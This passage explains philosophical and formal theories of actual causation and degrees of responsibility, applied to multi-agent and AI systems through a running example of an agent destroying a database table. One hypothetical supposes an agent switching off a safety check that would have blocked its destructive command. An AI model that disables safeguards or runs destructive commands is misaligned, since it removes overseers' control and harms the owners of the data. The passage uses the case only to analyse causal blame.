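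The new definition has the practical advantage of needing no judgment about what is normal. People can dispute such judgments. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) uses one to deny that an antidote saves a victim whom nobody poisoned, but acknowledges in a footnote that some readers thought it quite typical for an assassin to poison a drink. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) notes that adding variables to the model can also change the verdict on that case. What an agent knew is a more factual question, and for a software agent it may be possible to answer it from the log.

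The definition allows only actions in causes and contingencies, so an investigator can't hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy and Billy throw without seeing each other, the definition counts their two throws together as a cause and doesn't distinguish between them.

A different problem arises when an agent rereads its whole history before every step, because changing any of its actions then changes its information at all later steps. A cause can therefore contain at most one action by that agent, and any later mistakes that also needed correcting go into the contingency. An investigator who reads only the list of causes could miss them.

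### Degrees of responsibility

Agents whose actions were all causes of an outcome can still differ in how responsible they were. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has degree 1, so the degrees don't have to add up to 1.

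Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one rifle has the live bullet. The marksman who fired the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thought all ten rifles were equally likely to have it, each has degree of blame 1/10. Neither number is meant to measure moral responsibility, since the definitions ignore intentions.

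Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the measure to agents by defining an agent's degree as m/k, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If several causes give different values, the agent gets the highest.

This has the strange consequence that an agent could reduce its responsibility for one wrong by planning more of them. In the example with two chances, an assassin who would have given up after the first attempt has degree 1, while one who was ready to try again has degree 1/2, because the contingency now contains an action. By the same formula, an assassin prepared to try at ten successive chances would have degree 1/10.

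Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of k, so the assassin gets degree 1 in every version. They also replace the highest value with a weighted average over all the causes and contingencies, so the result can reflect how many ways an agent had to change the outcome. But if an accomplice stood ready to poison the water at the second chance, the accomplice's action would still count towards k, and the assassin's degree would fall to 1/2.

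### The card-game experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to see how often the definitions disagree outside invented stories. Two teams of two play, and each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In each round, a prize card is revealed, all four players choose a card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. The team with the most points after N rounds wins the game.

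The researchers treated one team as the agents and the other as part of the environment. The agents followed simple rules, such as matching the value of the prize when possible, while their opponents chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers collected 50 games that the agents failed to win. They then searched through alternative plays to find every cause, limiting each cause and its contingency to four actions in total.

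Even simple games had outcomes with many causes. One five-round game ended in a 0–0 draw, with every player matching every prize. Nineteen combinations of cause, alternative and contingency would have given the agents a win. For instance, the first agent's team would have won if that agent had opened with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5.

In each six-round game, the two agents took 12 actions between them. In at least half of these games, the Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more actions in causes when the agent's information would have been different. The but-for test included three or more such actions in at least half of the games. The Halpern-Pearl definition usually found 13 or more causes per game, and in most games at least four of them also broke the minimality requirement.

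Correcting these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum of 50 to 112 percent, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. Each maximum adds together the changes for both agents, so it can exceed 100 percent, and it comes from the game that changed most, so it isn't typical. The original Chockler-Halpern measure was the most sensitive to the information requirement, but correcting for minimality changed its result in only one of the 250 games.

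These results show that the choice of definition can greatly change how responsible an agent appears. The method of averaging matters too, since in the drawn game most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the researchers considered more alternatives and contingencies. The results can't show that the new requirements are right, because they count how often older definitions break rules that the researchers themselves proposed.

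The experiment assumed that the investigator knows every agent's policy and all the hidden noise, and it used exhaustive search. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced a faster search that concentrates on promising changes. In a ten-card version of Euchre, this search needed at most 420,000 simulated steps to find the exact degrees of responsibility, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion.

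Hidden noise was harder to handle. When the researchers didn't give their method the noise, it sampled ten possible settings of the noise for each game and averaged the results. More than 75 percent of its estimates were within 0.25 of the correct degrees. But many were not exact, even with enough computation to solve most of the sampled games, because the record of a game may not contain enough information about the noise.

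### Judging policies instead of actions

Both poisonings are difficult cases because later actions respond to earlier ones. One way to handle this is to judge each agent's whole policy, including what it would have done in other circumstances. Mu and Najib (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, with an example of two cars approaching a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

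The crash is certain if neither car brakes. Its probability is 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both do. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, which averages how much each participant adds over every order in which they could join:

- First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets more responsibility because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, since a crash would have had a probability of 0.12 even if both cars had done their best.

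In the two-drinks example, this method gives the assassin 1 and the bodyguard 0, because the assassin's policy kills the victim wherever the antidote is. In the example with two chances, the assassin gets 1 whether or not a second attempt is planned. The method therefore supports the verdicts that Triantafyllou and colleagues favour, without special rules about information.

However, this measure doesn't identify what caused a particular outcome. The original database agent's policy loses the records with probability 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the safest policy, so its responsibility would be about 0.23. That number is the same whether a run destroyed the records or did no damage.

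### Splitting an effect between behaviour and environment

An investigator who knows that an early action made a difference may also want to know how. The action may have changed what other agents did later, or it may have changed the outcome through the environment. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate these two routes with the following formula:

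total effect = effect through later actions − reverse effect through the environment

Let y be the actual outcome, and let Y₁ be the outcome if we change the action and let everything respond. Let Y₂ be the outcome if we leave the original action alone but make all agents act later as they would have done after the change. With E for the expected value given the recorded run, the formula is:

E[Y₁] − y = (E[Y₂] − y) − (E[Y₂] − E[Y₁])

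Suppose the careful database agent takes a backup, runs the broad command and hits the table, and this time the restore works. We want to know what effect skipping the backup would have had on the records' survival. In the Gumbel-max model, the relevant probabilities are:

| Backup | Command | Chance that the records survive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Broad, as in the actual run | 1 |
| No | Narrow, as the agent would then choose | 0.8 |
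| Yes | Narrow | 1 |
| No | Broad, held at its actual value | 0 |

The total effect of skipping the backup is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The effect through later actions is 1 − 1 = 0, because the choice of command doesn't matter when there is a working backup. The reverse effect through the environment is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Subtracting this from the effect through later actions gives the total effect, 0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

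Adding the effect through later actions to the ordinary effect through the environment would give the wrong total. We get the ordinary effect by skipping the backup and holding the command fixed, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. That value describes an agent that runs the broad command without a backup, which this agent never does.

The formula is always true, but it isn't the only way to divide the total. We could instead say that losing the backup lowers the chance of survival by 1, and that the agent's switch to the narrow command then restores 0.8. This split also totals −0.2, but it includes the effect of the agent's caution, which the published formula sets at zero. An investigator should therefore be careful about treating either split as the true contribution of behaviour.

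Both splits give the same result for the run in which the restore failed. Skipping the backup would have raised the chance of survival from 0 to 0.8, entirely because the agent would then have run the narrow command. So if taking the backup caused that loss, it did so only by leading the agent to take a bigger risk.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their formula on simulated sepsis treatment, in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one case where treatment failed, overriding the AI at step 10 would have led to success with probability 0.82. About 0.37 of that probability came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 0.45 from the direct change in the patient's condition. The researchers used the Shapley value to divide the 0.37 between the AI and the clinician, and the AI received the larger share. They suggest that a clinician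 who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should bear only 73.5 percent of the blame for not overriding it.

They also divided the part that ran through the environment among the patient's later states. Each state's share depended on how much knowing the luck at that step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In this case, nearly all of it went to step 13.

To test the method more widely, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the separately measured effects through the clinician and through the AI could differ from the combined effect by as much as 95 percent. The Shapley shares always add up to the combined effect. These calculations assume noise monotonicity, which for the two delete commands amounts to the nested model, but the general pattern held when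 the researchers tried five other random orderings of the possible states and actions.

In another test, a language model told two simulated robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model responded by sending the robot to a different destination. The method attributed all of the effect through later actions to the robot and none to the language model, because the language model could affect the environment only through the robot. That reasonably describes who moved the object, but an investigator who wants to know who chose the destination would also need to look at the instructions.

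In the sepsis results, the clinician's share of the effect through later actions shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI grew, and it fell to zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this intuitive because such a clinician no longer intervenes, but a hospital might regard accepting every recommendation as a decision in itself.

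## Tracing what produced the outcome

In every test so far, an investigator compares the recorded run with one that never took place. Under a process theory, the investigator instead looks for a connected physical process from the event to the outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* explains, the main difficulty is to distinguish causal processes, such as billiard balls crossing a table, from things that only look like them, such as moving shadows.

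### Marks and conserved quantities

*Causality without Counterfactuals* (Salmon, 1994) reviews the answer Salmon gave ten years earlier. A process is anything that keeps a consistent character over time, such as a stone in flight or a shadow on a wall. A causal process can also transmit a *mark*, which means that a change made at one point remains at every later point without further intervention.

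Suppose a spotlight rotates in the middle of a round building. A pulse of light travelling from the lamp to the wall is a causal process, because a red filter in its path makes it red for the rest of the journey. The spot that sweeps around the wall is a "pseudo process", because a piece of red glass at the wall turns it red only while it is passing the glass. Two processes interact when they meet and both leave with a lasting change. Causes reach their effects through a network of causal processes and interactions.

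The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found a counterexample in which someone puts a red lens on the lamp just before the spot reaches the red glass. The spot turns red at the glass and stays red afterwards, as if it had transmitted the mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to require that the spot would have stayed white without the mark. Another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, concluded that such counterfactuals were central to the theory and that it didn't need the processes. Froeyman also argues that the mark theory collapses into a counterfactual one in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*.

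Salmon then gave up marks and adopted most of a proposal by Phil Dowe. It uses *conserved quantities*, such as momentum and electric charge, whose total stays the same in a closed system. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, states it in two parts:

- A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is a meeting of such paths that involves an exchange of a conserved quantity.

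A stone thrown through a window carries momentum from the thrower and exchanges some of it with the glass. In Salmon's example, a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window at almost the same moment. The ball's momentum before impact is about equal to the total momentum of the ball and the broken glass afterwards, while the molecule's is far too small to account for the breakage. We can therefore identify the ball as the cause without asking what would have happened if it had missed.

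Salmon required a causal process to *transmit* a quantity, not just possess it. The process must keep the quantity from one point to another without exchanging any of it on the way. When a spot of light sweeps round a wall, the lit part of the wall has energy at every moment, but the energy comes from the lamp, not from the part that was lit a moment earlier. Taken literally, Salmon's requirement means that a bullet's flight isn't a single causal process, because the bullet constantly exchanges momentum with the air. Salmon accepted that in practice we have to ignore exchanges too small to matter.

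### Which properties mattered

In the recorded database run, a chain of this kind connects the broad command to the loss of the customer table. The agent's command travels to a server as electrical signals, the server signals a disk, and the disk changes the physical state of the cells that held the table.

In a 1995 paper on Salmon's theory, Hitchcock objected that such a network doesn't show which properties of a cause mattered. Suppose a billiard player hits the cue ball with a chalked cue, and the cue ball knocks the eight ball into a pocket. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and a smudge of blue chalk, and the cue ball carries both to the eight ball. Only the momentum explains why the eight ball goes in, but the network of processes and interactions is the same for both.

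Kitcher had already objected that the theory couldn't separate relevant interactions from irrelevant ones. Salmon replied that the revised version partly does so, because it identifies the quantity that a process transmits. This is a good reply for billiard balls, since the effect is itself a change in momentum.

Tracing the physical process is less helpful for the database. A broad command and a narrow one may send almost the same charge and energy through the same cables. The important difference is which files each command covers, and to show that this matters, we would have to ask whether a command covering different files would have left the table intact. In 1997 Salmon conceded part of Hitchcock's point, accepting that connecting processes don't explain an outcome unless we also know which factors affect its probability.

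### Causes that are absences

On a strict process theory, skipping the backup did not cause the loss, because a missing backup carries no charge or momentum.

Dowe accepts this result and calls the relation between the skip and the loss "quasi-causation". He defines it by combining genuine causation with a counterfactual. The absence of A quasi-caused B if A did not occur, B did, and there was some event x such that:

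1. x caused B.
2. If A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with x.

In the database run, A is the backup, B is the loss and x is the broad command. The first condition holds because the command caused the loss. The second holds if the restore would have worked, provided we count repairing the damage as interacting with the command. Dowe's theory therefore requires counterfactuals for the skipped backup but not for the command.

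Dowe thinks we often can't tell causation from quasi-causation. For example, holding someone's head under water kills them by preventing them from getting oxygen, so it is quasi-causation, though it looks like a clear case of causation. He adds that the difference seldom matters in practice, because both relations can guide decisions, provide evidence and support explanations.

Dowe also uses quasi-causation to explain why our intuitions about absences vary. Someone who fails to report what they know about a planned terrorist attack may seem to have caused it. But nobody seems to cause penguins' deaths by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark. He treats both as quasi-causation, and says that considerations such as knowledge and negligence explain why they seem different.

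Schaffer, by contrast, counts absences as genuine causes. In one of his examples, pulling a gun's trigger removes a catch that was holding back a spring. If removing an obstacle can't be a cause, then pulling that trigger doesn't cause the shot.

Software has the same problem. Many systems delete a file by removing its entry from an index, which leaves the data on the disk until another program writes over it. There, the broad command destroys the records only by removing what protected them from being overwritten. A strict process theorist would have to say the command merely quasi-caused the loss, and would need to know how the system deletes files before reaching a verdict. That is a serious disadvantage for anyone investigating an agent's run, since the agent's decision and the company's loss are the same whichever way the system deletes files.

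### Hall's two concepts

Hall calls it "double prevention" when an event prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. In his main example, Suzy is flying to bomb a target, and Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no connected process leads from his shot to the bombing.

Hall argues that people believe five things about causation that can't all be true of the same relation. Two of them fit dependence: an outcome's dependence on a separate event is enough for causation, and omissions can be causes and effects. The other three fit production:

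- *Transitivity*: a cause of a cause is itself a cause.
- *Locality*: a continuous chain of intermediate events connects a cause to its effect.
- *Intrinsicness*: whether a process is causal depends only on its own events and the laws of nature, not on what else is happening nearby.

The conflict arises, for example, when an agent switches off a safety check that would have blocked the broad command, then runs the command and deletes the table. The loss depends on switching off the check, but nothing passes from the check to the table, so this dependence violates locality.

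Suppose the check would have expired anyway before the command ran. The loss then no longer depends on switching the check off, which violates intrinsicness because the agent took the same actions and the command reached the table in the same way.

In Hall's counterexample to the transitivity of causation, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, but he trips over a tree root and she breaks it. The breaking depends on his tripping, and his tripping depends on his setting out to stop her. If dependence is causation and causation is transitive, then his setting out to stop her was a cause of the breaking.

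Because of these conflicts, Hall treats dependence and production as separate kinds of causation. He analyses dependence as the but-for test and offers a more tentative account of production for deterministic worlds. A set of events is *minimally sufficient* for a later outcome if the outcome would have followed had those been the only events at that time, and no smaller set of them would have been enough. In simple cases, the events in such a set are the ones that produce the outcome.

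Hall handles a harder case by matching it to a simple one. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle in much the same way whether or not Billy throws, so if it is a producer when she throws alone, it is also a producer when they both throw. Hall admits that the match is never perfect, because the gravity of Billy's rock slightly changes the path of Suzy's, and he doesn't say here how close the match has to be.

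One argument for a separate concept of production is that we sometimes know the cause of an event without knowing what would have happened otherwise. In an example from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, forces act only over tiny distances, and only one particle, Q, comes close enough to particle P to affect it. If P starts to move, the collision with Q must be the cause. We can know this even if we don't know whether something else would have moved P without Q.

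Hall considers the objection that positing two concepts of causation is extravagant. He replies that it makes sense to look for a single concept first, just as it makes sense to look for lost keys first where the light is good, but that this is no evidence that there is only one. Others might prefer to say that there are two kinds of causation but only one concept. Hall doesn't mind, as long as they agree that the two kinds need different analyses.

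A more radical objection is that only production is really causation. Hall agrees that production seems more central, but argues that dependence plays too large a role in explanations and decisions to leave out. The database example supports him. The company's best single fix is to make backups compulsory, and it would be strange for an account of what caused the loss to omit the missing backup.

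Hall's arguments show that dependence and causation by omission both conflict with locality, intrinsicness and transitivity. They don't show that the last three form a single concept, and he adopts this grouping only as a working hypothesis. In his talk *Causal Reality*, Strevens proposed a compromise in which there is one underlying causal reality but two levels of discourse about it.

### Production in equations

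In a structural causal model, a chain of production consists of variables whose values help determine one another, since the equations contain no momentum or charge. Absences cause no special difficulty, because "B = 0", meaning that the agent took no backup, can be a link in the chain just as "C = 1" can.

Many of these definitions start from a legal test called the *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. Lee and Bareinboim restate it for causal models. A set of values is sufficient for a result if it guarantees that result whatever values the other variables have. A value is a direct NESS cause if it belongs to a sufficient set of actual values that would not be sufficient without it. A value that starts a chain of direct NESS causes leading to the result is also a NESS cause. If a restore would have worked in the recorded database run, the hit and the missing backup were sufficient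 for the loss only together, so both are NESS causes.

The test accepts too much, however. Suppose a switch S sends current through one of two circuits, K1 and K2, and either circuit lights the same lamp:

- K1 = S
- K2 = 1 − S
- Lamp = 1 if K1 = 1 or K2 = 1

In the actual case, S = 1 and the lamp is lit. The switch position guarantees current in the first circuit, and that current guarantees light, so S = 1 is a NESS cause. But the lamp would have lit with the switch in either position, so the switch seems only to have determined which circuit carried the current.

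In 2018 Beckers and Vennekens added an asymmetry requirement, under which an event is a cause only if its alternative would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. This excludes the switch, because S = 0 would have lit the lamp through the second circuit. But it also excludes Suzy's throw in the case of the two throwers who never miss. If she hadn't thrown, her rock would not have hit the bottle, and Billy's would have hit and broken it. Not throwing would therefore have been a NESS cause of the breaking.

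Beckers revised the requirement in 2021 so that it compares causes only along the path the actual cause took. Suzy's throw broke the bottle through her rock, but if she hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken through Billy's rock. The paths are different, so her throw counts as a cause again. But the two positions of the switch also use different paths, so the switch counts as a cause too.

Beckers's 2025 definition, which replaces some arrows in the model with uncertainty, doesn't solve this problem. Beckers notes that it gives almost the same results as the 2021 version, and Lee and Bareinboim prove that the switch counts as a cause under it. The definition allows an investigator to delete the arrow from the second circuit to the lamp, and without that arrow, the lamp might have stayed dark if the switch had been in the other position.

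### Productive actual causation

To get both cases right, Lee and Bareinboim require a cause to meet a test of dependence and a test of production. An event X = x caused the outcome if there is an alternative x′ that meets three conditions:

1. *Dependence*: the outcome would not have occurred if x′ had replaced x and some other variables (possibly none) had taken chosen values. These must be variables that x′ alone would leave unchanged, but their chosen values need not be the actual ones. No smaller group of these variables could have prevented the outcome, whatever values the others in it took.
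2. *Production*: a path of arrows leads from X to the outcome. Every variable between them changes value when we make the changes in condition 1, and is itself a cause of the outcome under this definition.
3. *Asymmetry*: if x′ had been the actual value, it would not have met conditions 1 and 2.

The switch fails the first condition. Moving it changes both circuits, so we can't set either separately. The lamp also lights anyway. The current in the first circuit is still a cause, because the lamp would have been dark without it.

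For Suzy's throw, we can suppose that Billy didn't throw, because her throw has no effect on his. The bottle then survives if she doesn't throw either, though neither change alone would have saved it. Her throw meets the second condition because it breaks the bottle through her rock's hit, which would not have happened without the throw and is itself a cause. It also meets the third condition because, if she had not thrown, her not throwing could not have met the first. Throwing would have broken the bottle whatever Billy did.

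Billy's throw fails the second condition. The only path from his throw to the bottle goes through whether his rock hits it. His rock didn't hit, and it still doesn't hit when we remove his throw, so nothing along the path changes.

Lee and Bareinboim compare their results with those of earlier definitions on these two cases and a third, in which two fires reach a building and either alone would have burned it down.

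| Definition | Is the switch a cause? | Is Suzy's throw a cause? | Are both fires causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected answer* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern-Pearl (2001, 2005 and 2015) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only jointly in the 2015 version |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2018) | No | No | Yes |
| Beckers (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim (2026) | No | Yes | Yes |

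The database run may also contain a switch. In the nested noise model, the narrow command might have hit the table too. If it would have, the agent's choice decided only which command deleted the table. Suppose we give each command's hit its own variable. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, the broad command's hit caused the loss, but the choice of the broad command over the narrow one did not. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the choice is also a cause, because we can hold fixed that the narrow command hit nothing. Lee and Bareinboim's answer seems more useful for judging the decision, since the other choice would have led to the same loss.

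The definition applies only to single events, and Lee and Bareinboim leave joint causes for future work. It also counts an antidote as a cause of survival when nobody poisoned the drink. They regard this as a question about what is normal, which they would handle separately.

Their algorithm is fast when each variable has few direct causes. On random models with 20 variables and at most three direct causes each, it typically took less than a second, while their implementations of the earlier definitions exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables.

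### Why the level of detail decides the answer

Lee and Bareinboim's definition can distinguish preemption from a switch only if the model represents them differently. Suppose we leave out the flights of the rocks and say that the bottle breaks if Suzy throws, or if she doesn't and Billy's rock hits it. Since Billy never misses, this amounts to "the bottle breaks if Suzy throws or doesn't throw". If we leave the circuits out of the lamp example, we get "the lamp lights if the switch is on or off". The two equations have the same form, so any definition that relies only on the equations must treat Suzy's throw and the switch alike.

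An investigator can restore the difference by adding intermediate events, such as the rocks' hits, or by describing the outcome more precisely. Lee and Bareinboim illustrate the second method with a server that receives files from two people, Alice and Bob. What counts as a cause depends on how the server handles the conflict and how we describe the result:

| What the server does | Outcome we ask about | Causes |
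|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first file | Alice's file is there | Alice's request |
| Keeps the last file | Bob's file is there | Bob's request |
| Keeps both | Both files are there | Both requests |
| Any of these | Some file is there | Both requests |

If we describe the outcome too precisely, almost anything that affected its details would count as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim reply that we can usually infer from the question how precise to be. Someone who asks why the bottle broke wants to know why it broke instead of staying whole, not why it broke into these particular pieces.

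Adding intermediate events doesn't help with early preemption, as in the purge variant of the database example. If the cancelled purge would have destroyed the table, running the broad command works like the switch, because it starts one destructive process and stops another. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, running the command then did not cause the loss, even if the model includes every step of both processes. This is hard to accept, because the purge never ran and the command destroyed the table.

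They discuss the same problem in a version of the throwing example where Billy holds back because he sees Suzy throw, and they suggest two solutions. One is to record who broke the bottle. In the database example, the outcome would become "the command destroyed the records", which does depend on running the command. But describing the outcome this way assumes part of what the analysis is supposed to find.

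Their other solution is based on the legal doctrine that a person's voluntary act breaks a chain of causes. If Billy's decision was voluntary, we can treat it as independent of Suzy's throw and hold it fixed. A scheduled purge involves no decision, so this solution doesn't apply to it. If the backup were a second AI agent, the investigator would have to declare whether its choice counted as voluntary, and that declaration could determine the verdict.

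### Working backwards through the actions

Another way to trace production is to start from the outcome and work back through the recorded actions. Researchers have developed this approach in the *situation calculus*, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, present the method in two steps:

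1. Find the action that changed the outcome from false to true, with no later action changing it back. This is the direct cause.
2. Find the action that made it true that the direct cause was possible and would bring about the outcome. This is an indirect cause. Repeat the step for that action, and continue until no earlier action made the difference.

In their example, a robot sends a message from location 0 and then moves to locations 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The robot may become vulnerable when it enters location 1 or 2. In the recorded run, it enters location 1 safely and becomes vulnerable on entering location 2. The move to location 2 is the direct cause. The move to location 1 is an indirect cause, because the robot could not have reached location 2 without it. The message and the move to location 3 are not causes.

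This method handles the purge better than Lee and Bareinboim's definition. Running the command, with a hit as its result, brought about the loss, so it is the direct cause. The method does not consider the cancelled purge. It also gives a sensible answer for the agent that switches off a safety check. If the check would have blocked the command, switching it off made the command possible and is an indirect cause.

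Skipping the backup is harder to classify. There was no backup at the start of the run, and skipping it didn't change that. If the agent could have run the broad command straight away, it was already true that a hit would lose the records, so the skip made nothing new true and isn't a cause. If the agent had to complete step 1 before running any command, the skip is a cause, because it made the command possible. But taking a backup would also have completed step 1, so the method would count taking the backup as a cause of the loss in a run where the restore failed. Neither version explains why the missing backup mattered.

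The method also requires the outcome to be false at the start, so it can explain how the records were lost but not why they survived in a run where nothing threatened them. It assumes actions happen one at a time, though Khan and colleagues say they are working on simultaneous actions.

### When the log omits the results

A log may record what an agent did without recording how chance affected each action. There are then several possible versions of the run. Khan and colleagues keep only the versions in which the outcome occurs, since the investigator already knows that it did, and define two relations:

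- An action *certainly causes* the outcome if it is a direct or indirect cause in every one of these versions.
- An action *possibly causes* the outcome if it is a direct or indirect cause in at least one of them.

Suppose we know the robot's moves and that it ended up vulnerable, but not where it became vulnerable. The move to location 1 certainly caused the vulnerability, because it either made the robot vulnerable or allowed the later move that did. The move to location 2 only possibly caused it, because the robot may already have been vulnerable. The number of possible versions of what happened can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so Khan and colleagues avoid listing them all. They rewrite a question about the situation after the last action as one about the situation before that action, and repeat this until they reach the start of the run.

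Both relations apply to the agent's actions, not to the results of chance. Khan and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to blame nature, but do not settle the question. In the database run, their approach would count the broad command as a cause but would not list the unlucky hit separately, although the hit is the event that passes the strictest counterfactual tests.

The two relations also leave out how likely each version is. Suppose an agent with no backup runs the broad command twice, each command has an independent 0.5 chance of hitting the table, and the log shows only that the records are gone. The first command destroyed them if it hit the table, and otherwise the second did. Each command is therefore a possible cause but not a certain one. However, the first command hits with probability 0.5, and a miss followed by a hit has probability 0.25, so the first command is twice as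 likely as the second to have caused the loss.

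## Following the risk of the outcome along the path

Fatemi and Gowda calculate how likely an outcome was at each point of a run, then look for events that raised this probability and whose effect lasted until the outcome occurred. They place their account in the tradition of Salmon and Dowe because it follows what actually happened, but they track a probability instead of a physical quantity such as momentum or charge. It therefore makes no difference to their account whether a system deletes a file by erasing it or by removing its entry from an index.

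Fatemi and Gowda's practical motive is that structural causal models are hard to build for large systems. An Atari video game has nearly 30,000 variables at each time step, and a short game has tens of millions. They want a method that can find causes from recorded data, without a causal graph or interventions.

### Grit and reachability

Fatemi and Gowda define an event as a change in one or more components of the state or the action, over an interval short enough that the change goes in only one direction. They call those components the event's *ruling variables*. The same change at two different times counts as two events. Chance results and actions are both events, so in the database example the hit is a candidate cause just as the broad command is.

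Omissions fit this definition less easily, since skipping the backup doesn't change whether one exists, only whether one is still possible. We can treat that possibility as the ruling variable. If the model recorded neither whether a backup was still possible nor the agent's latest action, an investigator couldn't identify the skip as an event.

The probability of the outcome also depends on what the agent will do next. Fatemi and Gowda reason that a genuine cause should make the outcome more likely even if every later choice works against it. They therefore define two quantities for each state:

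- *Grit* is the lowest probability of the outcome that any future choice of actions could secure.
- *Reachability* is the highest probability of the outcome that any future choice of actions could give.

In the recorded database run, they change as follows:

| Point in the run | Grit | Risk under the agent's policy | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| After skipping the backup | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
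| After choosing the broad command | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the hit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Grit starts at 0.01 because the agent can still take the backup and run the narrow command. Once the agent skips the backup, grit rises to 0.1, the risk of the narrow command, which is now the safest option. After the agent chooses the broad command, it has no decisions left, so grit and reachability are both 0.5.

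Grit is calculated only from the probabilities in the MDP, so it doesn't depend on the agent's habits or on hidden noise. Each state would have the same grit for a careful agent that runs the broad command only when it has a backup, although that agent's policy gives it a different risk. The broad command also raises grit from 0.1 to 0.5 in the disjoint, independent and nested models alike. An investigator can therefore avoid the untestable assumptions that Dawid objects to.

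### The three conditions

According to Fatemi and Gowda, event A caused outcome B if and only if:

1. A was over by the time B began.
2. A raised expected grit, and grit then stayed above its level at the start of A until B occurred.
3. A's ruling variables contributed to the rise, and their contribution was larger than the combined effect of any other variables that lowered grit at the same time.

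The second condition uses *expected* grit because the event may not determine the whole state in which it begins. The log of the database run specifies every state, so that example needs no averaging. The requirement that grit stay up is meant to exclude events whose effect something later cancelled. The third condition excludes variables that happened to change while something else was raising the risk. Fatemi and Gowda also offer a stricter version for identifying a dominant cause, whose ruling variables must contribute more than all the others.

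In the recorded run, the skip, the broad command and the hit each raise grit, which never falls back. Only one thing changes at each step, so the third condition also holds and all three events are causes.

The careful agent takes a backup, runs the broad command, hits the table and loses the records when the restore fails. Grit is 0.01 before and after the backup, then rises to 0.05 with the command, 0.1 with the hit and 1 with the failed restore. Under the conditions, taking the backup didn't cause the loss because it didn't raise grit, even though this agent would have chosen the narrow command without a backup.

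### Learning grit as a value function

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on, and the *optimal value* is the highest that any policy can achieve. Fatemi and Gowda's "value lemma" proves that grit and reachability are both optimal values for suitably chosen rewards.

To find grit, we give a reward of −1 when the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, end the run at the outcome, and count late rewards as fully as early ones. Each run then scores −1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected score is minus the probability of the outcome. A policy that maximises this score makes the outcome as unlikely as possible. Therefore:

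grit = −(optimal value with a reward of −1 for the outcome)

reachability = optimal value with a reward of +1 for the outcome

For the database example, we can calculate grit by working backwards. With no backup, a hit is worth −1 and a miss is worth 0, so the broad command is worth −0.5 and the narrow one is worth −0.1, which is better. With a backup, the broad command is worth −0.05 and the narrow one −0.01. At the start, the agent can choose between no backup, worth −0.1, and a backup, worth −0.01, so the optimal value is −0.01 and grit is 0.01.

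In a larger system, standard learning algorithms can estimate these values from recorded runs, without a list of the transition probabilities. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, had already proved a version of the lemma and applied it to intensive care records of patients with sepsis. They looked for "dead-ends", states where the patient will die whatever treatment follows. In the later terminology, a dead-end has a grit of 1. They found that 12 percent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death.

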